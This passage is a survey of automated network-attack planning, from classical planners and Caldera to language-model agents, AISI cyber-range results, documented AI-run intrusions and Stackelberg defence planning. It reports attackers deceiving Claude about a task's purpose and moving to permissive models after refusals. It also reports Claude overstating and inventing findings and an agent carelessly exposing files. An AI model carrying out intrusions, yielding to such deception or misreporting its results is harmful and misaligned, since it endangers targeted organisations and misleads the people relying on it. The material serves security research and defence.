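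They built their models from scans of two real organisations, whereas earlier work had used invented networks. Planning took 116 seconds for the first, which had 35 machines. They report 3,270 seconds for the second, which had 95, but they give the same figure for the size of the plan, so one of the two may be a mistake. The scans showed what each machine ran, and the researchers added uncertainty by assuming that each might run any operating system found in its part of the network. They did not carry out the plans.

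To find out how much worse the simplification makes the plans, they compared the contingent plans with POMDP policies on tiny networks sampled from the same data.

| Machines, programs, weaknesses | POMDP: reward | POMDP: seconds | Contingent plan: reward | Contingent plan: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 291 | 0.75 | 256 | 0.009 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 270 | 587 | 245 | 0.18 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 139 | 3,349 | 115 | 0.19 |
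| 3, 5, 7 | no result | no result | 104 | 0.3 |

On the five networks that the POMDP solver could handle, the contingent plans earned 7 to 20% less reward than the solver's policies. A planner that chose actions at random earned almost nothing on most of these networks. The contingent planner ignores costs and likelihoods, which explains part of the gap. Shmaryahu and colleagues set the rewards themselves and called them the weakest part of the comparison.

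### Caldera

All these models require a list of what might be true. Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, objected that an intruder often can't make such a list. They were working on adversary emulation, which tests a defence by imitating the known behaviour of real attackers in an authorised exercise. Their program, Caldera, runs these exercises automatically, starting from a machine that the simulated intruder already controls.

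*Automated Adversary Emulation* (Miller, Alford and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A check for a known weakness has a limited set of answers, so a plan can have a branch for each. But an intruder who takes over a machine may find accounts and connections to machines that the attackers didn't know existed, and a plan can't have branches for these. The paper therefore gives its planner only the facts that the intruder knows to exist, a set that grows as the intruder learns more. The intruder may know that a fact exists without knowing whether it is true. After finding a new account, for example, the intruder can check whether it belongs to an administrator.

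They concluded that the program should look for the best next step instead of a complete plan. After every step, Caldera's planner updates its knowledge, works out which steps are now possible, builds several short plans and scores them. It takes the first step of the best plan and discards the rest. The score of a plan is

R(a₁) + R(a₂) ÷ 2 + R(a₃) ÷ 3 + …

where R(aᵢ) is the reward for the step in position i. Suppose that reaching some data is worth 12, taking a machine is worth 2 and gathering information is worth 1. A plan that takes the machine and then the data scores 2 + 12 ÷ 2 = 8. A plan that gathers information first scores 1 + 2 ÷ 2 + 12 ÷ 3 = 6. The formula favours early success, so Caldera pursues its goals as soon as it can, whereas some real intruders wait until they control the whole network. A kind of step also earns the same reward on every machine, which makes it difficult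 to direct the planner at a particular one.

Applebaum, Miller and Strom (2016) first tested their planner against other techniques in a simulation. In the approach Miller and colleagues describe, the planner generates a complete network that fits what the intruder knows, plans an attack on it and records the best first step. It repeats this with many different generated networks and takes the step chosen most often. In simulation, this did better than working through the steps in a fixed order or using a greedy strategy that chose steps without planning ahead.

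A second version guessed only a few facts at a time, such as who administers the machines already found. It performed significantly better than the first, which suggests that the errors from inventing a whole network outweigh the benefits.

Neither version went into Caldera itself, because its description of a network was too detailed to guess. The planner that Miller and colleagues built into Caldera tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It makes no guesses, and treats a step that would discover machines as adding one unnamed machine. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps, so the planner can't look far ahead, even with rules that skip redundant steps.

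Caldera took over entire laboratory networks with this planner, and Miller and colleagues found the planner more adaptable than the fixed sequence it replaced. They acknowledge that they did not test it rigorously. The evidence that looking ahead helps therefore comes from the simulations, which used different planners.

Caldera later moved away from goal-directed planning. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) explain in *CALDERA* that contributors added new steps faster than the team could write complete descriptions of their preconditions and effects. By then the program came with nearly a thousand steps, many of them imported automatically from another project. The planners supplied with it worked through the available steps by priority or in stages. They still used what earlier steps had found, but no longer reasoned about how to reach a target. The work of describing actions had limited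 attack planning before, and here it led the team to drop a planner that researchers had already built.

*AI attack planning for emulated networks* (2021), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents one planner that works out the whole attack beforehand and another that alternates between planning and acting, as Caldera did. Both depend on a large body of knowledge that had to be engineered for the purpose.

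### Learning in simulators

Reinforcement learning offered a possible way to avoid that work, because nobody has to describe what the actions do. A program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which action to prefer in each situation. Learning takes far too many attempts to be done on a working network, so researchers built simulators.

An open-source simulator from 2019 modeled attacks as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state was the known configuration of the network, the actions were scans and attacks, and the rewards reflected the value of the machines taken. Each action succeeded with some probability. Standard learning methods found the best attack routes, but were practical only for small networks with few actions. In 2021 Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, which simulates an intruder who already controls one machine and tries to spread to others.

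*A Survey on Penetration Path Planning in Automated Penetration Testing* describes reinforcement learning as suited to unknown and changing networks. This is true only to the extent that the simulator used for training resembles the real network, and there are good reasons to expect policies learned in simulators to do badly outside them. If a simulator decides at random whether each attack succeeds, independently of earlier attempts, a program can learn to repeat a failed attack until it works, which rarely helps on a real machine. Alford and colleagues also point out that simulators replace time with turns. In a real network, events happen quickly and the result of an action may arrive late, so a program trained on complete and immediate results may act on old information.

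One response was to practise on emulated networks, in which real software runs on virtual machines. Li, Fayad and Taylor did this in 2021 by connecting Caldera to a reinforcement learning framework. The program then encounters real delays and failures, but learns much more slowly. If each step takes 30 seconds, 100,000 practice steps take about 35 days on one emulated network, while a simulator can run them in minutes.

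Alford and colleagues suggested learning the action descriptions instead, from Caldera's templates and from records of what happened when Caldera ran them. A planner could then use those descriptions to work towards a goal again, and a learning program could use them to practise without touching a network.

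## Language-model agents in test networks

A planner needs someone to describe every action, and a program that learns by trial and error needs a simulator that behaves like a real network. A language model can start without either, because its training text already covers common software, known weaknesses and penetration testing methods. It can read what real machines return, such as error messages and configuration files, and write its next command based on that. Wang and colleagues note that earlier planners could not interpret such untidy material or write specific commands. They either worked on very simplified networks or produced only abstract plans.

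Early systems built on language models still needed a person to supervise them. The models sometimes invented commands, which the supervisor had to catch before running them, and they got stuck in unproductive loops until the supervisor redirected them.

The agents also lost track of long tasks as the text they had to read grew. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word), the model has 200,000 tokens to read by the 200th step. In the network of four machines, the line showing that W can also connect to Q may be 150 steps back. Unlike a classical planner, an agent can overlook this connection, and it will then give up when the route through P fails.

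Some developers therefore had the model keep a written outline, such as a tree of tasks or a to-do list, and update it during the test. This gives the model less to keep track of, but the model still writes the outline and can get it wrong. Two research groups moved part of the work out of the model.

### Choosing tasks instead of commands

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied authorised attacks that must pass through many machines to reach their target. Most earlier tests of language models had used puzzles or a single machine. The researchers built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, partly modelled on public reports of real breaches. The attacks relied on publicly known weaknesses, so much of the difficulty was in combining them.

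The researchers first ran existing systems on ten of the networks, in most cases five times each, with models that included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Only one system made real progress, a simple program that gave the model a command line and instructions the researchers had written with an expert. With Sonnet 4, it took some of the data in two networks. Caldera also failed.

To find out why, Singer and colleagues wrote a correct solution for each network and broke it into tasks, such as gaining access to a particular server. The best existing system completed between 1% and 30% of these tasks, depending on the model. The agents worked on tasks irrelevant to the goal, made mistakes on relevant ones, and easily lost access to machines they had already compromised. The amount of text they had to read also kept growing.

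In Incalmo, the language model chooses only the next high-level task, such as examining part of the network or taking over a machine, and other software carries it out. That software also stores what the agent has learned, so the model doesn't have to search a long text for it. Users of the hierarchical planner SHOP2 wrote down how to break a job into tasks, whereas Incalmo's designers wrote down how to do each task and left the choice and order of tasks to the model.

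With Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one key asset, meaning an important machine or set of data, in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier system, also with Sonnet 4, did so in 3. Incalmo took more key assets than that system in 37 networks and the same number in the other three. Its successful attacks lasted 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The first figure of 37 is a count of networks, and Singer and colleagues separately measured how likely a single attempt was to succeed.

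Better planning does not explain the whole gap. The earlier system had failed at 70% or more of the individual tasks, and Incalmo gave those tasks to software with expert knowledge built in. Without that software, a model with a perfect plan might still have failed often. Incalmo also succeeded in most networks with small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, which suggests that the software did much of the difficult work. Singer and colleagues conclude that the level at which the model works matters more than its size, but that level determines both what the model plans and which tasks it leaves to the software.

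The researchers published Incalmo's code and argued that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. They also reported their results to the leading AI companies. They could not test OpenAI's reasoning models, because safeguards in the public service blocked the attacks.

### A classical planner choosing the steps

Wang and colleagues began by comparing existing systems. They drew 120 test systems at random from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software, and disguised them so that models could not recognise them. They avoided popular hacking puzzles because published solutions were probably in the models' training text. They measured how far each attack got using eleven milestones, from listing the services on a network to obtaining private data.

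The strongest system was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 without modification. It was not designed for penetration testing, but it did much better than every specialised system and needed the least human help. It corrected its own code and managed subtasks well, but had trouble keeping a long plan coherent, following complex chains of reasoning and using specialised tools.

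Wang and colleagues then built CheckMate, in which a classical planner tracks the known facts, works out which actions are possible and chooses the next one. A language-model agent carries out the action, and a model translates the result into facts for the planner. CheckMate had a success rate more than 20% higher than Claude Code's, took less than half the time and money, and gave more consistent results from run to run.

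The design removes an old obstacle to using classical planners on networks. Core Security's planner needed a full map before it started, while CheckMate's planner starts with the information the agent has and revises its description after each action. But the planner is complete only relative to that description, and a language model writes part of it. If the model misreads a result and records that P can't connect to D, the planner will drop that route even if it is open.

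The test systems were also much smaller than Singer's networks, so the comparison gives less evidence about how a planner would help an agent navigate a network of dozens of machines.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Its tests use a simple agent program and allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

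A long chain of steps is hard even for an agent that rarely fails at any single step. If an agent got each step right 90% of the time and could never retry, it would complete a 32-step chain in about 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in about 72%. Real agents can retry, so their success also depends heavily on whether they notice mistakes and recover from them.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack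 industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, the following month, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones is only weak evidence that the newer model is better. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had solved that range before.

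The results also depend on how many tokens the agents may use. According to a chart published by The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o soon stop making progress on The Last Ones however many tokens they get, while the newest ones keep advancing well past a million. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. An agent that lost track of its task would gain little from extra tokens, so this is indirect evidence that newer models have partly overcome the weakness that Incalmo and CheckMate were designed to address.

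AISI measures progress on shorter tasks by how long they take a human expert. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the task length models can handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview, which came about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI says it is unclear whether the jump is a one-off or part of a faster trend.

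### Zero Energy

Both of those networks had weak defences and a route that the designers had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

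The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the part used for research, and they received no other guidance.

| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
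| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules.

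Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. But chance can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range while the two Astra models solved it in every finished run.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the services that blocked them, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Unlike a classical planner, which works from a fixed list of actions, these agents in effect added new actions as they went.

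Several conditions made the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to signs of an attack.
- One of the security features of Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
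- The machines lacked security updates issued since September 2026.

A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. In a planning model, this removed some preconditions at the start of the attack. AISI had not planted any weaknesses, and its reviewed design did not show this accidental one. The mistake makes the range a less strict test but does not make it unrealistic, because real networks have accidental weaknesses too.

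GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every finished run but did less well in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of complete attack scenarios, which require planning and recovery from failed steps. The average success rate on them was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the "Hard" ones and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

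### Does added structure still help?

Incalmo and CheckMate both improved on models from 2025, but later results suggest that the strongest models may no longer need such help. Claude Code's lead in Wang and colleagues' comparison is an early sign. Many of the systems it beat gave their models added structure, such as a tree of tasks, a summary of the situation or a team of specialised agents, but Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, made up for the lack of that structure with a better model.

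Results from AISI's ranges suggest the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same objective on the same network, so only the model differed. A fixed set of tasks might even have hindered the agents on Zero Energy, where they had to devise their own techniques. The planner SHOP2 was similarly limited when its methods left out refuelling.

CheckMate, however, improved on Claude Code, the agent that had beaten the older structured systems. AISI also thinks its simple agent program understates what models can do. It expects that better surrounding software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results on Zero Energy.

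When a model already succeeds in every run, adding structure such as a planner can only save time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost three times as long as its fastest and cost more than three times as much, so a typical run probably includes a lot of wasted effort. If a planner halved the median cost, as CheckMate did with a different model on smaller systems, it would save about $84 per run. That saving matters little for a single test but more for a company that wants to test its network every week.

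Small models gain the most from software that handles the details of an attack. With such software, Claude Haiku 3.5 could attack most of Singer's networks, while a much stronger model without it failed almost everywhere. This matters for a company that can't send information about its network to an outside AI provider and might have to run a small model on its own computers.

Structured planning also makes a test easier to supervise. Wang and colleagues point out that plans made inside a language model are hard to control, interpret or improve systematically. However capable the model is, the people in charge of an authorised test can inspect a planner's list of facts and actions before the next step.

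None of these experiments ran the newest models on the same network with and without a planner, so it is unknown how much a planner still helps them. The best guess from the existing results is that structure now has little effect on whether the strongest models succeed on a small network, but more effect on the cost of the attack and on what weaker models can do.

### From a range to a real network

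An agent that solves a test range might still fail against a similar company, partly because a long attack gives defenders time to respond. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and nobody responded to alerts on Zero Energy either. Both ranges therefore come close to the assumption in early attack graphs that an intruder never loses access. If a security team had a hypothetical 10% chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out, a run of 15.4 hours would go undetected about 20% of the time, and a run of 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. Two models that both solved the range in every finished run could therefore do very differently against a team that responds.

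An agent might also behave differently if alerts had consequences. It could work more quietly, which would probably take longer, or it could fail to realise it should. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Zero Energy answers only part of that question, because its defences were automatic.

Zero Energy also differs from most company networks. It is small, has no real users or forgotten old systems, and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use outside cloud services to manage accounts and security. Not all of these differences make the range easier to attack than a real network. An agent that can attack a carefully designed network may find an untidy one with outdated software easier, at least until it has to deal with thousands of machines instead of a few.

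The agents also had a narrow goal, to obtain one administrator's secret. They did not have to find valuable data, copy it unnoticed or keep their access for weeks. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could supply judgement where the agent lacks it and might need the agent for only a few steps.

A failed test is also weak evidence that a company's industrial equipment is out of reach of these agents. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, but a newer version of the same model completed it a month later.

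Sceptics doubt that high scores in such tests mean much for the outside world. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, cites the argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as that model on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions but much weaker evidence about what the models can do, because companies release their models with safeguards that AISI switches off for its tests, and an attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out.

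## Attacks carried out with AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have published accounts of real intrusions in which a language-model agent chose at least some of the steps. Most of these companies sell AI models or security products, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Each also sees only part of an attack. A company that runs a model sees what attackers ask the model to do, while a company that investigates break-ins sees what attackers left on the victim's machines.

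### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using the coding agent Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsors the group, and confirmed that a few of the attempts succeeded.

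People chose the targets and approved the main decisions: the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen logins to get further, and the final choice of data to take. Between these approvals, Claude worked mostly alone, on several targets at once. It mapped their systems, looked for weaknesses, worked out what each stolen login gave access to, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the attackers. The operators had misled it about the purpose of the work.

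Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person. In one example from the campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a target, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the working time was at most about 14% in both examples, which fits the estimate. These figures measure only labour, and the person still decided during the review whether to go ahead with the attack.

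Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False findings are especially damaging in a long plan because later steps depend on earlier findings. The problem has probably shrunk since 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every finished run, which would have been very unlikely if it had regularly acted on passwords it had invented.

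The campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. It also suspects that attackers use other leading models in the same way, but it can observe only the use of its own.

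### Written playbooks and bare goals

By 2026 some attackers were leaving out human approvals. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of the year, which The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) attributes to a financially motivated group. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login credentials using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. This took less than six hours, according to ITPro, and the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

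The person supplied the goal and the instructions, which served as playbooks. The agents managed the search and fixed errors without continuous human input. The playbooks loosely resemble SHOP2's methods, but a language-model agent can improvise when a playbook leaves something out.

Gizmodo quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers have long used scripts but are increasingly replacing them with systems that make "dynamic decisions" without human oversight. According to CyberInsider, the researchers considered the campaign significant for its speed and independence rather than its techniques, which already existed. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". The number of stolen credentials is a poor measure of the harm, since some may have expired or given access to nothing important.

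*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated. A person chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it where to look or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. Core Security's planner could not have started from so little information. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, says the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. Many of these groups manage with older open models.

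### An agent that changed its plan

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model as an autonomous agent. The files included the record of a session on 7 May 2026, from which Unit 42 could recover only one human instruction, the opening task.

The agent first chose a program with a known weakness and found 84 installations of it online. Its attempts failed because the weakness depended on settings the targets did not have. The agent judged the remaining installations too few to be worth the effort and dropped the program. It then surveyed ten families of software and picked a more widely used product, with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three that ran a vulnerable version.

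The agent noticed only then that this attack also required a condition its targets did not meet. It looked for the condition on more than 50 other systems, found it on none, and had compromised nothing when the record ended. In planning terms, the agent had overlooked a precondition. A classical planner whose description of the attack included that precondition would not have chosen those systems. But someone would have had to give the planner the facts about each system, which the agent spent much of the session collecting.

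The same attacker did better by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The manual attacks used different weaknesses on different targets, so the results are not a fair comparison of a person and an agent. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly and expects it would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings.

The agent also exposed its operator. When told to share files, it made the attacker's whole working directory public, including the session records, target lists and access keys. Unit 42 learned of the operation this way, and notes that the attacker had carefully hidden traces elsewhere. Anyone who delegates a task to an agent risks having it done in a way that breaks a condition nobody stated. MAPGEN's operators had the same problem with plans that satisfied every written rule.

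The attacker also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account that it believes belonged to this attacker. Unit 42 thinks such safeguards probably pushed the attacker towards the most permissive model.

### An attack without a person

On 16 November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out the whole intrusion without human involvement (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, November 2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several cooperating agents that looked for weaknesses in widely used software, prepared attacks and launched them by itself. Stolen data on the attackers' server came mostly from French media, entertainment and education websites.

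People still built the system, and it is unclear whether a person or the agents chose French websites, so "no person at any stage" describes only the intrusion. Google's evidence that the builders speak Russian comes from comments in the code, including one on where to enter the access keys for the AI models. Google did not link the operation to a known group or a state. Its claim to a first goes further than Anthropic's, because the people behind the 2025 campaign approved each major step. It also goes further than Unit 42's case, in which the agent worked alone but did not get in.

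The tools made the attackers faster but left conspicuous traces on the targeted systems. Automation also produced many failures. Otto reports that after two serious flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations that summer.

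### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a calmer view of what is new. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, three officials report a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers were using agent software written for authorised security testing.

Officials say a program called Artex is receiving the most attention, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Artex was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had already given advice on dealing with such programs.

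This is evidence against the argument by Incalmo's designers, made when they published their code, that such tools help defenders more than attackers. The evidence is not conclusive, because a count of incidents leaves out the weaknesses that testers found and fixed with the same software.

According to the officials, none of the weaknesses that the attackers used were new, and the software gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. It made them faster and more persistent because it searches exhaustively, adjusts at once when something fails, and is cheap to run against many targets. The officials concluded that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen.

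Other figures from Google, reported by Otto, are less reassuring. Google counted 22 cases in August 2026 of attackers using a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about, up from 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Prompt updating does not protect against these flaws, because no update exists yet. But Google counted attacks both with and without AI, while the officials were describing incidents that involved agents.

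Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned on 3 November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. These accounts can both be true, because attacks that use AI can multiply while remaining a small part of the total.

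Like Google, the officials found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but they warned that future software might prioritize stealth. Investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones, so reported cases would look noisy even if some agents worked discreetly. Model providers can also miss attacks. The Hacker News reports that a group Google links to China is suspected of running an open model on its victims' cloud systems, where no AI company can monitor its use.

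The conclusion about good practice may also depend on which models the attackers had. The officials attributed the low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models" and partly to illegal resale of access to commercial ones. A week later the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the results "a significant step up in cyber capability". If attackers get models that strong without safeguards, the NCSC's experience from the autumn will be a weaker guide.

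### How the agents planned

The published accounts contain little about planning itself, and none is evidence that criminals use classical planners. Anthropic and Unit 42 describe the attackers' software at some length, but neither mentions a planner that searches through states. ITPro reports that the attacker used a chatbot to "plan, build, and execute" a campaign, but it uses "plan" in the everyday sense of preparing something.

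It is often unclear whether the model did any of the planning. Anthropic writes in one place that Claude broke complex attacks down into separate tasks for other copies of itself, and in another that Claude carried out specific technical actions on the operators' instructions while the surrounding program tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. In the first description the model decides the order of the work, while in the second it works within a procedure that people wrote. The second arrangement is roughly the reverse of Incalmo, where the model chooses the tasks and other software carries them out. The campaign may have combined the two, with a fixed order of phases and the model choosing what to do within each.

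Most of the 2026 cases also needed little planning ahead. An attack that works on one system in a hundred is a poor way to target a particular company, but an agent that tries it on 1,000 systems will succeed ten times on average, and each success may take only a step or two. The incidents in the NCSC's account fit this pattern, because the software tried all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Such an exhaustive search benefits much more from speed and low cost than from planning.

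Planning matters more once an intruder is inside a network and has to find a route to something valuable, as in The Last Ones. The 2025 espionage campaign is the best documented real example. Anthropic reports that Claude mapped internal networks and moved through them with stolen logins, but doesn't say how many routes Claude tried, how many dead ends it reached, or how many openings it recorded and then overlooked.

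## Planning methods in network defence

A defender can use the same network model as an attack planner, and usually has better information to put into it. In the example of the company with four machines, an intruder goes through W and then through P or Q to reach the data on D. Suppose it costs 10 to fix the weakness on W, 3 on P, 3 on Q and 8 on D. Fixing W or D alone blocks every route, while fixing only P or only Q leaves a route open. The cheapest way to keep the intruder out of D is to fix both P and Q, for a total of 6.

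Rating the four weaknesses separately would probably put P and Q last, because the intruder can do without either of them. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) says testers commonly assess weaknesses more or less in isolation, propose remedies for single ones, and leave the customer to decide what to do.

When each attack step needs control of one machine and each fix repairs one machine, standard methods quickly find the cheapest set of fixes that blocks every attack route. The problem is harder when one fix protects many machines, or when the defender lacks the resources to block every route.

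### Stackelberg planning

If the defender has only 3 to spend, it wants the fix that makes the attacker's best remaining attack as poor as possible. Stackelberg planning finds such fixes. The defender moves first by applying fixes, and the attacker sees the result and plans the best reply. The method is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond.

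The model is a classical planning problem with two separate sets of actions, one for each side. The attacker has a goal, and the defender only wants to make that goal as costly as possible to reach. For each state s that the defender can create,

- L(s) is the lowest cost of the fixes that create it;
- F(s) is the cost of the attacker's cheapest plan from it, or infinity if no plan exists.

A state is worth considering unless another is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. The planner returns every such state, giving the defender a list of sensible choices with different costs.

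If the cost of each attack step is again −ln p, the attacker's lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to work. In this example, taking W always succeeds, and the routes from there succeed with the probabilities used earlier, 0.45 through P and 0.40 through Q.

| Fixes | Cost | Attacker's best route | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | through P | 0.45 |
| Q | 3 | through P | 0.45 |
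| P | 3 | through Q | 0.40 |
| P and Q | 6 | none | 0 |
| D | 8 | none | 0 |
| W | 10 | none | 0 |

The sensible choices are to fix nothing, to fix P, or to fix P and Q. The first 3 units of money lower the intruder's chance of success by only 0.05 and the next 3 lower it by 0.40, so a defender who can afford 3 has good reason to ask for 6.

The basic method tries every set of fixes and runs an optimal planner on each resulting network. The number of sets doubles with each additional fix, so *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) adds several shortcuts. A fix that doesn't interfere with the attacker's current best plan can't make the attacker worse off. The best plan goes through P, so the program doesn't start with Q. Once it has found a set costing 6 that stops the attack, it also ignores every set that costs more.

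Translating a Stackelberg planning problem into a single classical one for an ordinary planner is not a general alternative. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) reports that such translations can make plans exponentially longer in the worst case, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

### How large a network it can handle

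Speicher and colleagues tested the method on 3,263 problems, most of them about transport or puzzles. The security problems came from 36 artificial networks with 50 to 600 machines, and the possible fixes were to close a connection to a machine or to update software on it. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and four gigabytes of memory. The number of possible fixes strongly affected how many security problems the program solved.

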